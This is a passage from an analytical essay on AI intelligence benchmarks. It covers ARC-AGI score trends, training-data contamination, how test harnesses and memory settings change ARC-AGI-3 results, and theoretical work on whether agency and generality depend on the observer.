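| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The table slightly favors the small networks. Their scores come from the public evaluation puzzles, while the large models' scores seem to come from unpublished ones, which have generally been harder on ARC-AGI-1.

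Chollet's definition could rank either TRM or Gemini higher, even though TRM did better with far less training. The formula counts only knowledge that helps with the task, and most of what Gemini learned from the internet is irrelevant to coloured grids. Suppose both systems solve the same puzzle, with a generalisation difficulty of 0.2 and experience of 0.2. If TRM started with 20% of the solution and Gemini with 60%, their scores are 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Swapping the percentages reverses the ranking. Nobody has measured either percentage, but TRM's could plausibly be the higher one, because people who had studied ARC designed it specifically for such puzzles.

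A comparison would also need puzzles that both systems can solve, and the published percentages don't show which ones those are. Even then, it would cover only grid puzzles, because neither small network can attempt the many other tasks that Gemini can.

### From 3% to 95.8%

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of the first version, but its puzzles often combine several rules or require a series of steps that each depend on the one before. This made brute force much less useful. The brute-force program that won in 2020 scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, o3 on its medium setting scored 53% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% as little more than noise.

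That November, a team from NVIDIA won the annual competition with 24%, after training a small model heavily on generated practice puzzles. By then, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could score 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, without changing the model. It used a harness, which is software that has the model check and improve its answers. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

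In eighteen months the best models went from solving almost none of the puzzles to solving almost all of them. ARC Prize had warned early on that such scores might partly reflect practice. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report giving Gemini 3 Deep Think tables of digits without mentioning ARC or colours. Its reasoning still included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those digits. The researchers conclude that ARC data were well represented in the model's training, by accident or on purpose, and that this helped it, though they couldn't say by how much.

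The colours are good evidence that Gemini had been exposed to ARC puzzles, which have been public since 2019. They aren't evidence that it had been exposed to the private ones, and knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Practice on a massive scale is the bigger worry. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could have a model generate puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeatedly. After millions of such puzzles, most private ones would resemble something the model had practised on. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand to prevent this, because developers could have used a generating program to make more, but they no longer need one if a model can imitate his puzzles.

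Practice probably explains only part of the rise in scores. The released o3 had very likely seen ARC puzzles too, and it failed on new ones in the same format. NVIDIA's team practised as much as it could and reached 24%, although its entry cost only 20 cents per puzzle. Scores have also risen steeply on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games. Most likely, models became better at working out unfamiliar rules and also had more relevant experience, but nobody knows how much each contributed.

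### How to tell practice from intelligence

The most direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with ARC-like puzzles and once without. A similar comparison exists for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the 27-million-parameter network from which Jolicoeur-Martineau developed TRM. Liao and Gu list its score as 40.3% when it trained on the worked examples of both the training and the test puzzles, and 31% when it trained on only those of the test puzzles, so the extra puzzles raised its score by about nine percentage points.

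Only a developer could do this with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, and it would be expensive. Practice would explain very little of the rise if the copy trained without ARC-like puzzles still scored around 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and most of it if the copy scored 10%. Neither result would measure the model's priors, because training on program code or geometry problems may also supply part of the solution.

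Outsiders could instead change the format, by renumbering the colours at random or moving the same kinds of rules to hexagonal grids, and give the new puzzles to people as well. If a model relied on practice with ARC, its score should fall more than people's scores do. But the change mustn't create a new difficulty. When Beger and colleagues switched from digits to pictures, the models' scores collapsed, but many of the rules they gave were still the intended ones. The models often couldn't work out the size of the grid from the picture, so the collapse was partly due to trouble reading the images.

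In 2019 Chollet suggested scoring a solver by how much feedback it needs to master a puzzle. The solver would ask for new inputs to the same puzzle, answer them and get feedback until it was reliably right. This measures learning more directly than the percentage of puzzles solved, but a system that had already practised the rule would need hardly any feedback and would look like the fastest learner. The method therefore works only with puzzles unlike those in the system's training, and outsiders can't check what a commercial model was trained on.

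## 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and scores that change with the test set-up

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to Chollet's suggestion of scoring a system by how much feedback it needs. The system plays unfamiliar games and scores higher if it finishes them in fewer actions. By November, the best score had risen from less than 1% to 100%. How much of that rise is due to the models depends partly on what the test set-up lets them remember.

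### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though a game may use only some of these controls. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In a public game called s5i5, clicking on certain cells lengthens, shortens or rotates coloured parts, and the player has to discover these effects and work out their purpose. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

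Each game has several levels. The first is easy and shows how the game responds, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers again allowed only core knowledge, so there are no letters, numbers or pictures of keys, and green doesn't mean "go".

*ARC-AGI-3* describes a test, similar to Kolmogorov complexity, that the designers used to keep the games different from each other. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

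Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 others, which it calls semi-private because the companies' computers have to receive them during the test. It gave the private games mostly different rules from the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

### Counting actions

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for a completed level as

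level score = (h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline. An unfinished level scores 0. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing marks.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise inefficiency more heavily, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks rather than half.

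Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a system that finishes only the first four can get at most 10/15 of the marks, or 66.7%. The total score is the unweighted average of the game scores. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The system loses little, because finishing on the last permitted action would earn only (1/5)², or 4%, of the marks for that level.

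Counting actions measures experience in Chollet's sense more directly than the puzzles did, because each action gives the player more information about the game. But it doesn't measure priors, and it doesn't measure other resources separately. The paper calls using one number to represent data, time, computing and risk an "opinionated decision".

### Choosing the human baseline

Suppose four people finish a level in 8, 10, 16 and 22 actions. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the baseline, which would be 10 actions. It now uses the median player, or the slower of the two middle players when the number of players is even, which gives 16. The same 20-action run by a system would score (10/20)² = 25% on the first baseline and (16/20)² = 64% on the second.

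ARC Prize announced the change in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, after players and developers had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games. One problem was luck: in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice put the lowest action count out of reach however well they played afterwards. When the baseline was a run that efficient, one unlucky guess could dominate the score.

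The other problem was that ARC Prize capped each level at 100%. Someone could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still end up below 100%, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one. ARC Prize therefore raised the cap to 115%. In a five-level game, a player who reaches the cap on the first four levels and gets 64% on the last now scores 98%, where the old cap would have given 88%. The score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%. (The formula in the paper squares the ratio after applying the cap, which would allow 132% on a level, but the paper's own explanation and the methodology document both say 115%.)

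According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point, for both people and AI. The small gain isn't surprising for AI, because models scored below 1% at the time and a level that a model never finishes scores 0 on any baseline. The choice of baseline matters much more for a system that finishes most levels but wastes moves, like the one in the example. The small gain for people is harder to explain, and ARC Prize gave no separate figure for them.

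The new baseline still excludes everyone who failed to finish a level. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this is true of the group and not of each person in it. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. According to its figures, people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 12 people finished sp80, so the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of the two.

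momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that this method guarantees a high human score while the square punishes anything below it, and guesses that an average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public game records that the average tester scored 48%.

momom2 calls the original contrast between people at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", which goes too far, since ARC Prize published its selection rule. But the contrast does compare individual models with a standard that few individual people meet. Something like 50% against less than 1% would have been a fairer summary in March 2026, and that was still a very large gap.

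### What the harness forgets

The harness in ARC-AGI-3 passes each new game state to the model and the model's move back to the game. It also controls how much of the model's earlier moves and reasoning is included in its input, which matters a lot when a game takes hundreds of moves.

ARC Prize at first allowed only a very simple harness on its official leaderboard. Every model got the same short prompt and no tools, and the harness carried the model's visible reply forward to its next turn. The paper argues that an AI with general intelligence won't need people to build a special harness for each new task, and says ARC Prize wants to measure the AI, not the people who designed the harness. To illustrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

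In a less extreme test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write code to search its own history. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. But tr87 isn't one of the three games the paper says the researchers worked on, so these results suggest that the harness helped with one new game and not with another. That is weaker evidence against harnesses than ARC Prize's conclusion implies.

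In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. This puzzled OpenAI, because the model had beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved long-standing problems in mathematics. The company's researchers looked at the runs and found that the test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI trains its models to think in hidden messages before they reply, and without its earlier messages GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on each turn. It could still see a record of its moves with brief notes, but the harness deleted the oldest part once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

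OpenAI then kept the hidden reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which condenses a long conversation into a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that it uses these settings in ChatGPT.

ARC Prize responded that its official scores avoid provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The dispute was over whether the set-up was in fact equal for every provider, because ARC Prize may have used an older kind of interface to OpenAI's model that lacked features that Claude's interface had.

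Both sides could appeal to fairness. ARC Prize wanted to give each model the same software, and OpenAI wanted to let its model work the way it had learned to. A person whose memory was wiped after every move would also do badly at these games, and we wouldn't attribute that to a poor ability to work out rules.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the semi-private games. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other, which it calls the Provider Adapter harness, keeps the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks:

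| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different effort settings. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Changing the effort setting made a big difference to scores with the standard harness but hardly any with the adapter.

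With the standard harness, Astra unexpectedly scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and since its policy is to run each test once, chance may have played a part. A plausible explanation is that a model with its private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that thinking in private, where the harness doesn't keep it.

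Much of the adapter's benefit probably came from how it keeps and condenses the parts of the conversation other than hidden reasoning. In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, because it thought an AI would need to explore more. ARC Prize now says that frontier models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

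Astra does much worse when efficiency is measured in money. Its best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game before bonuses. Most of that payment is for their time, and ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Whether Astra is more efficient than a person therefore depends on which resource the evaluator counts.

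ARC Prize published both sets of scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result and labels them.

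OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize agrees that Astra met the standard it had set, but had said from the start that meeting it wouldn't prove general intelligence. Unlike most situations people deal with, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and always respond to the same action in the same way.

### Which model is ahead?

Two months later, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic swapped places depending on the harness:

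| | Standard harness | Adapted set-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6.2 Astra scores are ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2's 79% on the standard harness is from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Its 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without the harness used. Because that score is higher than 79%, it presumably comes from the adapted harness.

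The standard column supports the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 does better when both models have to rely on their own notes. It doesn't show that Claude is better at working out games, because a model could understand a game well but keep poor notes. It also doesn't show which model would do better in the products people use, where the provider's software manages the memory.

The adapted column compares each model together with its provider's memory features, so GPT-6.2 Astra's lead could come from the model, from OpenAI's software or from how well the two work together. The lead is also only 2.3 points, near the top of the scale, where one system has hardly any room to beat another. Because each score comes from a single run, even the 8.7-point difference in the standard column may be partly due to chance.

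It is easy to make the mistake of comparing a score from the adapter with one from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. The proper comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%. Readers of the ARC-AGI-3 column on ARC Prize's results page can still make the same mistake, because it lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%.

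The standard scores alone show that the models improved a great deal. The best score was 0.5% at the launch in March, 30.2% in late July, when ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5, and 79% in November. During this period, ARC Prize changed the standard prompt to explicitly invite the model to carry information forward, as it announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. But that change came before the July tests, so it can't explain the rise from 30.2% to 79%.

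The Decoder suggests that targeted training data and reinforcement learning could have contributed to Claude Opus 5's jump in score, which Anthropic hadn't explained. Keeping the games private doesn't rule this out, just as it didn't for the grid puzzles.

### Where the tested system ends

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, Astra with only its notes and Astra with its full memory are two different agents, because they act differently after the same history and so have different policies. Each has its own score, and neither score depends on anyone's opinion of Astra. But the definition doesn't specify which agent people mean when they ask how intelligent GPT-6 Astra is.

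The best reason for a common interface is that it keeps other people's work out of a model's score. Comparing two models requires holding everything else constant, because a clever harness can hide a large difference between them. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, against an official score of 30.16%. On those figures, an evaluator who let everyone use their own harness could hardly distinguish Claude Opus 5 from GPT-6 Astra, although Astra scored twice as high with the standard harness.

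But a common interface can still put some models at a disadvantage. If a company trains its model to rely on hidden reasoning, a harness that discards this reasoning handicaps that model more than it handicaps one that writes everything down. Legg answered the example of Stephen Hawking without his speech computer by saying that a bad set-up only hides intelligence, and that answer applies here too.

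The adapter, which lets Astra remember its earlier reasoning, also seems fairer for comparing Astra with a person, because ARC Prize's human testers remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next and didn't have to rely on notes. The standard harness is better for finding out how well different models manage with very little support.

Chollet's concern about developers suggests that an evaluator should exclude software built for the test and allow software that the system uses for everything, a more useful distinction than the one between a model and its harness. A harness that replays human solutions contains the answers, and one with strategies for these particular games contains some of the work of solving them. A general memory feature contains neither. OpenAI offers the features in the adapter to any developer for any task, so they give Astra no information about the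 games.

That standard is harder to apply when the system builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. In Chollet's formal account, an intelligent system produces skill programs, and Astra and its code fit those roles well. The programs didn't exist before the game began, so Astra deserves the credit for them. But ARC Prize's human testers couldn't run code, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

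The boundary also moves over time. Outside researchers first prompted existing models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built this technique into o1, its first reasoning model. The ARC-AGI-3 paper predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will also be built into models. momom2 criticises the original ban on harnesses by likening it to a ban on step-by-step reasoning in ARC-AGI-1. If OpenAI moved all of Astra's memory management inside the model, the standard harness could no longer remove it, and the same processing that ARC Prize now counts as a provider's feature would count as part of the model.

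## 2018–2026: Arguments that agency and generality are always relative, and the replies

The dispute over Astra's memory was partly about what counts as the agent, which Legg and Hutter's formula takes as given. Some researchers now argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on the observer, and one has argued that whether an agent is general depends on the choice of tasks.

### Agents and devices

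Shane Legg, who had helped define intelligence as a property of an agent, later helped define agency relative to an observer. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from Dennett's idea, which Sutton also adopted, that it can be useful to explain a system by its goals, and turns that idea into a calculation.

An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and tries two kinds of description. A device description says which output follows which input, such as "if the room is too cold, start heating". An agent description names a goal, such as "keep the room at the set temperature", and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer considers many descriptions of each kind and works out how probable they make the observed behaviour. If D is the weighted average for the device descriptions and G for the agent descriptions, and the observer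 starts out undecided between the two kinds, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (D + G).

A thermostat is a borderline case because its mechanism and its goal can both be described briefly. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. The neural network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is at the other extreme, because a full description of its mechanism is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

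Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons, which are the possible goals. Under the device descriptions, each move depends on the previous move and what is in the cell ahead. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent.

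In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. From these same moves, an observer who allows for changes of goal gets odds of about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent, while an observer who assumes that goals never change gets odds of about a trillion to 1 in favour of a device.

The verdict depends on the observer's assumptions, but the evidence can favour one observer's assumptions over another's. The observer who allows for changes of goal gave the triangle's actual moves a far higher probability than the other observer did with either kind of description.

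Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on the observer's computing power. If any program can serve as a device description, however slowly it runs, one such program will contain a goal and a method for planning how to reach it. The shortest device description can then exceed the agent description by at most the length of the planning method, which limits how strongly any behaviour can support calling the system an agent. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising device descriptions for their running time. On this account, calling something an agent is partly a way for a limited observer to save computation.

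Whether agency is relative does not affect an agent's universal intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's formula does not depend on whether the system has goals of its own. The formula gives a score to any policy, including a stone's policy of doing nothing, and the evaluator supplies the rewards.

### Four conditions for being an agent

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of agency requires a "reference frame", a set of choices that the system itself doesn't determine. They use an account of agency from philosophy and biology with four conditions, and claim that each condition requires such a choice.

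An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball doesn't. Abel and colleagues point out that whether a system meets it can depend on which causes the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example in *Discovering Agents*. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

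The next condition is having a goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Observers therefore need some principle for dismissing such goals as meaningless.

Finally, an agent must adapt. A program that follows a fixed rule can look adaptive because its output changes with its input, or unadaptive because the same input always produces the same output. Abel and colleagues conclude that an observer must first decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

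The choice of boundary is the least worrying of these conditions. A person holding a stick has more mass than the person alone, but that doesn't make mass relative to an observer, because these are two different objects. Abel and colleagues expect this reply and say their case also rests on the other conditions.

The choice of goal matters more, but observers can have good reasons for it. Attributing a goal to a chess program helps most people predict its moves, but doing the same for a rock doesn't help anyone predict where it will roll. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible rule for choosing frames. They call the choices arbitrary, but if such a rule works, many of the choices have a justification. They also acknowledge that they haven't yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim.

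"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" leaves open whether intelligence requires agency. If it doesn't, the paper's argument affects Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence only through the choice of boundary between agent and environment, because the evaluator supplies the goal and the formula doesn't depend on whether the agent adapts or causes its own actions. The argument applies more strongly to Wang's definition, which makes adaptation the essence of intelligence.

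### A theorem about generality

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with at least the breadth of human abilities. On Majumdar's definition, an agent is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a weight for each task, a way of scoring and a budget of resources. It must also meet nine conditions. One is breadth, which means the agent must be highly likely to reach a threshold score on a task drawn at random according to the weights. Others require it to learn from practice, benefit from earlier tasks, use tools and judge its own chances of success.

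Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under some weights and not under others. Agent A from the opening example scored 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. With a threshold of 0.5, A passes if the first environment has all the weight and fails if the second does.

Most of this conclusion is already in the definition, under which being an AGI isn't a property of the agent in isolation. The proof also puts all the weight on a single task, so an agent that can do only one thing could count as general, which the breadth condition was supposed to rule out. And a good score on one task doesn't guarantee that the agent meets the other conditions, such as benefiting from tools, so the proof works only if the agent is chosen to meet those as well.

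Leike and Hutter's result was harder to prove than Majumdar's and is more informative. They considered only weights from a universal machine, a restriction that Legg and Hutter had hoped would keep rankings reasonably stable. Majumdar allows any weights, and nobody had claimed that rankings would be stable without the restriction.

In another theorem, Majumdar claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weights given to tasks can stop an agent from being an AGI, as long as it fails some task. The proof doesn't support this, because a small change is enough only if the agent is already close to the most failure the definition allows. Suppose the definition tolerates failure on 5% of the weight. If an agent currently fails on none of it, an evaluator must move more than 5% of the weight to tasks it fails. If it already fails on 4%, moving just over 1% is enough.

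Majumdar also proves that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest possible weighted average is its score on its worst task. Majumdar takes this to rule out a standard that doesn't depend on the weights, but it provides one, because an agent that reaches the threshold on every task also reaches it on average under any weights. This standard is very demanding, and someone still has to choose the tasks and the threshold.

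### The whole profile

Someone who thinks intelligence belongs to the system can accept all these results and reply that the relativity disappears if we list every score with the conditions that produced it. Evaluators who disagree about whether agent A outranks agent B still agree on each agent's list, and any duplicate of A would have the same list as A.

The list can even include other people's reactions, as long as it specifies which people, such as the Turing test judges of 2026.

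AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists results that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a computer's command line. Two evaluators could agree on what Astra did and still give it different overall scores. One who gave 90% of the weight to the mathematics and the rest to the command-line test would score Astra at about 94%, and one who reversed those weights would score it at about 62%.

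The reply is correct but establishes little, because every object has a profile, including a stone. Leike and Hutter showed that, without weights, profiles covering all computable environments never rank one agent above another.

A dumbbell's weight on every planet and moon is also a profile, but we can calculate all of it from the dumbbell's mass and the local gravity. If a few numbers could similarly predict how an agent would do in any environment, we would have a strong case for calling those numbers its intelligence. Nobody has found such numbers for agents in general.

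Even if a system has a definite profile, evaluators may be unable to discover it. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) argues that reliable testing requires the evaluator and the system to overlap enough in what they sense and how they interpret it, and that the evaluator's results become less accurate as this overlap shrinks. An octopus might therefore be hard for people to test, but that is a limit on human knowledge and doesn't make the octopus's abilities depend on us.

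### Independent outputs per bit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a single number that is supposed not to depend on observers. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length of a full description of the system in bits, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one of them doesn't allow a noticeably shorter description of the other.

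Choi's main example is multiplication. A table for single digits stores 100 answers in about 700 bits, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or about 0.01. At the same rate, a table with 10,000 answers takes about 70,000 bits, so its density is about 0.0002. The method children learn at school takes about 800 bits, including the small table, and works for numbers of any length. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of n-digit numbers, so the method's density is about 6.6n/800. That is 0.017 for two-digit numbers and 0.83 for hundred-digit numbers, and it increases without limit as n grows.

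Choi says that a system "knows" a domain if its density keeps growing as the domain grows, and memorises it if the density shrinks towards zero. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't make this distinction. It gives a table that copies AIXI's first moves almost the same score as AIXI, although the table's density on Choi's scale would be close to zero.

The claim that Choi's formula is independent of observers depends on leaving correctness out of it. One odd result is that a program that simply repeats whatever someone types counts as knowing its domain and has a higher density than the multiplication program, because it is shorter and its outputs are as independent of each other as the inputs are. Choi could exclude it by requiring correct answers, but says that correctness is always relative to a domain, so someone would have to specify the domain and what counts as correct in it.

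Choi also accepts that C and N depend on the domain and on the level of description. Storing a neural network's numbers in 16 bits each instead of 32 doubles its density. Observers may even count outputs differently, since a poet might treat "a lovely dog" and "an adorable dog" as two ideas while someone else sees one.

According to Choi, whether the density keeps growing doesn't depend on the observer. But Choi's examples of systems that pass this test include a method for addition, a chess program, a large language model and the human brain, so the part of the measure that depends least on observers can't rank them.

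In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) measure how many bits a system needs to receive before it can reconstruct something, such as the next move in a chess game. They accept that the evaluator has to fix the tasks, the computing budget, the tools and what counts as a successful reconstruction. If a model needs 5 bits per move on its own and 4 with software that rules out illegal moves, the software saves 1 bit per move. A similar calculation could show how much a harness contributes to a result, although a component's value can depend on which other components the evaluator has already added.

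### What broadly competent agents have in common

Evaluators' disagreements about weights would matter less if their different aims all led them to select for the same underlying feature. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for a single environment. Any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals there must contain a world model, in the sense that someone could work out the environment's rules from how the agent acts.

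The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its rules don't change. Each rule gives the probability P that a certain action in one state leads to another. The goals consist of up to n steps, sometimes with a choice between sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

To see how the proof works, suppose that pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time. The tester asks the agent to bet on whether the door will open more than k times in 100 presses, and the agent's first move commits it to one side. If k is 10, a good agent bets that it will, and if k is 50, it bets that it won't. By varying k and noting where the agent switches, the tester learns that the probability is about 0.3, even if the agent never reports it.

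The error of an estimate P̂ obtained in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, a perfect agent gives an estimate within about 0.065 of the truth, and an agent guaranteed only half the best possible success rate gives one within about 0.09. With n = 10,001, both errors are below 0.01. So even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about its environment if it can handle long enough goals.

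Richens and colleagues also proved an exception for agents that only ever have to bring about the right state in the next step. Such an agent can do this perfectly without revealing anything about the probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents completely failed at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still recovered the rules with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

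The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and doesn't act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions and showed that competence at far fewer goals is enough. For agents that act at random, the proof requires δ below one half.

Richens and colleagues' proof is the best support so far for treating general competence as a property of the system. It uses only a small set of goals, but they expect many other sets would work. If so, two evaluators could test quite different goals in the same environment and still select for accurate knowledge of its rules.

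But the theorem covers only one environment at a time. An agent that does well in a forest and one that does well at chess contain different models, and an evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give each environment. An agent that looks up stored replies could also contain a model in this sense, because the theorem depends only on what the agent does. Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't identify the hidden computational profile that Wheeler thought Turing's judges were responding to.

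### When test scores agree

The property view would gain support if systems' scores in different environments rose and fell together, as people's scores on mental tests do. Qin and Zhang cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that language models' ability to compress data is almost linearly related to their performance on other tasks. If so, evaluators who measured compression would rank models in much the same order as evaluators who measured those tasks.

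In a small example from the ARC results, the five systems in the earlier table, from CompressARC to Grok 4, finished in the same order on both versions of the puzzles. Their scores on the two versions have a correlation of about 0.96, where 1 would mean the scores fall exactly on a straight line.

This agreement is limited, however. It covers only five systems, and both tests use coloured grids from the same designers. Adding almost any language task would put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of TRM, which can't attempt one. Scores can also rise together because some models had more training of every kind, in which case the correlation needn't hold for systems built in other ways. Even with a strong overall correlation, the order of the top few models can differ, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 when the harness changed.

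### Humans as the yardstick

Many definitions of AGI avoid having to choose tasks by using whatever people can do as the standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, think this is a mistake because human intelligence is specialised. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see, and that people feel general because they don't notice what they can't do.

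Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human chess player ever. Ordinary computers now play far better than he does, and writing a program that does so isn't especially hard. They conclude that Carlsen isn't objectively good at chess, only good for a human.

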